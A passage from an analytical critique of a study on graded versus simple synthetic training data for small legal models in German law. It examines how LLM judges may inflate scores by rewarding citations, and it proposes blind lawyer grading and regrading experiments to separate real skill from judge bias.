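A judge can also create a false gain by marking correct answers from the untrained model as wrong. Suppose 75% of Gemma's answers are legally correct both before and after training, and the judge passes 10% of the wrong ones each time. If it passed about 46% of the correct answers before training and 99% afterwards, the reported score would rise from 36.8% to 76.4%. This could happen if base Gemma usually left out the section number and the judge treated the omission as a mistake.

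Both datasets train the student to cite the law. Their prompts require every answer to name the law and the section. In the paper's examples, the easier graded answers begin "According to BGB § 857", and the answer to a web-document question also begins with the section it relies on. In the web-document example, the passage supplies the citation, so any model can copy it. This may be why the student has no advantage over GPT-5-mini on web documents.

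A lawyer would want the section number only if it is correct. But *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that even fake references sway both model judges and people. The civil-code questions come from sections that the students never trained on, so a student that routinely cites sections may well cite the wrong one.

Some judges fail correct answers because they differ from the reference. In *Beyond Case Law*, Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o compare its own answers about Korean fire-safety law with the fire agency's official ones. It agreed with human raters on 88.3% of the answers, wrongly failed 10.8% and wrongly passed 0.9%. It tended to wrongly fail answers when the official answer was short and its own was more specific.

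By those figures, GPT-4o marked as wrong 15% of the answers that people considered right. If GPT-4.1 marked as wrong the same share of GPT-5-mini's right answers but none of the student's, GPT-5-mini's corrected score would be about 74% instead of 62.7%. The student's lead would shrink from 13.7 points to less than 3.

However, closeness to a reference doesn't always help. The judge in *BenGER* marked the solutions that shared the most wording with the reference lower than the human graders did. Citing alone also can't explain the difference between the two datasets, because both taught it. The graded dataset gave its students far more practice in answering a client's question directly, which may matter more.

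#### Real skill in writing answers

Two models with equal multiple-choice scores can differ a lot in their written answers. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) tested three models on the exam that qualifies lawyers to decide disputes over public contracts in Poland. GPT-4.1 answered 74% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but no model passed the written part, which required a reasoned judgment. GPT-4o also marked the written work, and its marks often differed from the official examiners' marks.

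The graded dataset trains the skill that the civil-code test requires, giving a short answer based on one provision. A small model could plausibly overtake GPT-5-mini at this narrow task and remain well behind it at finding facts in an untidy document. I think the reported gain most likely reflects a real improvement in such answers, enlarged by a judge that gave higher scores to answers in the form the dataset teaches. We can't tell from the published scores how much each contributed.

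### What else differed between the datasets

Even a perfect judge couldn't attribute the graded dataset's advantage to its levels of difficulty, because the datasets differ in several other ways.

| | Simple | Graded |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs written | 15,734 | 31,777 |
| Pairs after filtering | 15,734 (no filter) | 23,905 |
| Prompts | 1 | 4 |
| Laws listed in the prompts | Criminal code, social code, constitution | The same three and the civil code |

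The graded dataset is 52% larger, and its students trained for longer, with seven passes over the data. Only the graded pairs went through the GPT-4 filter, which removed answers that the statute didn't support. This filter alone might explain much of the advantage if the simple dataset contains many unsupported answers.

The simple prompt omits the civil code, which could also matter because half of the tests cover it. The omission may be only a slip in the prompt, since the paper's example of a simple question comes from the civil code. But if the simple dataset contains a smaller share of civil law than the graded one, the tests favoured the graded dataset.

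The hardest questions, which combine several sections of law, probably contribute little to the gain because they make up only 441 of the 23,905 graded pairs, less than 2%.

### Which conclusions stand

The graded dataset, as published, very probably produces better students than the simple one. This conclusion doesn't need the judge:

| Base model | Test | Graded student's multiple-choice lead over simple student | 95% margin |
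|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | Civil code | 8.0 points | 2.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Web documents | 4.3 points | 3.5 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | Civil code | 4.0 points | 3.0 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | Web documents | 6.2 points | 3.7 |

All four leads remain significant after Holm's correction. General practice at multiple-choice questions is unlikely to have caused them, because both graded students scored slightly lower on MMLU than their base models, although Gemma's student gained 2 to 3 points on ARC. If GPT-4 wrote the test questions, any mistakes it made in the answer key should also have helped the simple dataset's students, but they gained almost nothing.

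Each dataset has only one training run per base model, all with the same seed, which is the comparison's weak point. The 8.0-point lead on Gemma would remain significant unless the standard deviation between seeds exceeded about 2.7 points, but the 4.0-point lead on LLaMA would be in doubt at just 0.9. Two quite different base models gave the same result, which makes it more credible.

The size of the judged gains is much less certain. By the judge model's grades, Gemma's accuracy on the civil code doubled, but we shouldn't expect a lawyer's grades to show the same. Bashir and colleagues also conclude that simple generation doesn't improve performance, which agrees with the LLaMA results and all the multiple-choice tests but not with the judge model's 9.8-point gain for Gemma. We can't tell from the published data whether that gain is real. We also can't tell whether the graded dataset did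 better because of its difficulty, filtering or size.

### The smallest experiment that would settle the rest

The first step needs no new training if the answers still exist. German lawyers would mark the answers of four models (base Gemma, its two students and GPT-5-mini) to 200 random civil-code questions, without knowing which model wrote which answer. If two models' marks correlate at about 0.5 across questions, 200 questions give an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 9.8 points.

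Each of the 800 answers needs two marks, one for whether the legal content is right and one for whether the citation is right. A student model that has only learned to cite will improve on the citation mark but not on the content mark.

One lawyer should mark all four answers to a question, so that a harsh or lenient marker affects every model equally. Legal experts disagree a lot when grading. In *BenGER*, the highest and lowest of three grades for the same solution differed by an average of 24 points out of 100. Short answers about one provision should be easier to agree on, and a second lawyer could mark the answers to 50 of the questions to check this.

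Two cheap regradings of all 2,860 answers would then help explain any error in the original marks. In the first, a program deletes every citation and GPT-4.1 marks the answers again with the same prompt. In the second, neutral judges mark the original answers.

*LEXam* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) is a good starting point for the neutral judges. The benchmark contains law exams in German and English, and two researchers with doctoral-level legal training wrote judging instructions that penalise false citations. Taking the lower of the scores from Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3 passed a test of whether a model can replace a human expert. This limits how much either judge can favour a student, but the harsher judge's score is always the one used, so the researcher should keep both scores.

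For each student, the combined results would point to one of these explanations:

| Lawyers' marks for content | Regrading | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the judged gain | Gap stays with neutral judges | Real skill that the multiple-choice test mostly misses |
| Show a much smaller gain | Gap shrinks without citations | The judge gave too much credit for citing |
| Show a much smaller gain | Gap stays without citations but shrinks with neutral judges | A preference particular to GPT-4.1, perhaps for its relative's students |
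| Show a much smaller gain | Gap stays in both regradings | Another habit, or a mistake that the judges share |

The second step would test whether the levels of difficulty matter. The researcher would run the same GPT-4 filter on the simple dataset, restrict both datasets to the same sections of law, and cut them to the same number of pairs. Training only Gemma, with three seeds per dataset, would take six runs. Bashir and colleagues needed 9 to 10 hours per run on a single A100 graphics processor, so all six would take less than 60 hours.

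The main measure would be the civil-code multiple-choice test. With three runs per dataset, a lead of 8 points would be significant if the standard deviation between seeds is no more than about 3 points. If the lead shrinks towards zero, most of the original advantage came from filtering, size or coverage of the civil code. If it stays near 8 points, the graded questions themselves make better training data.
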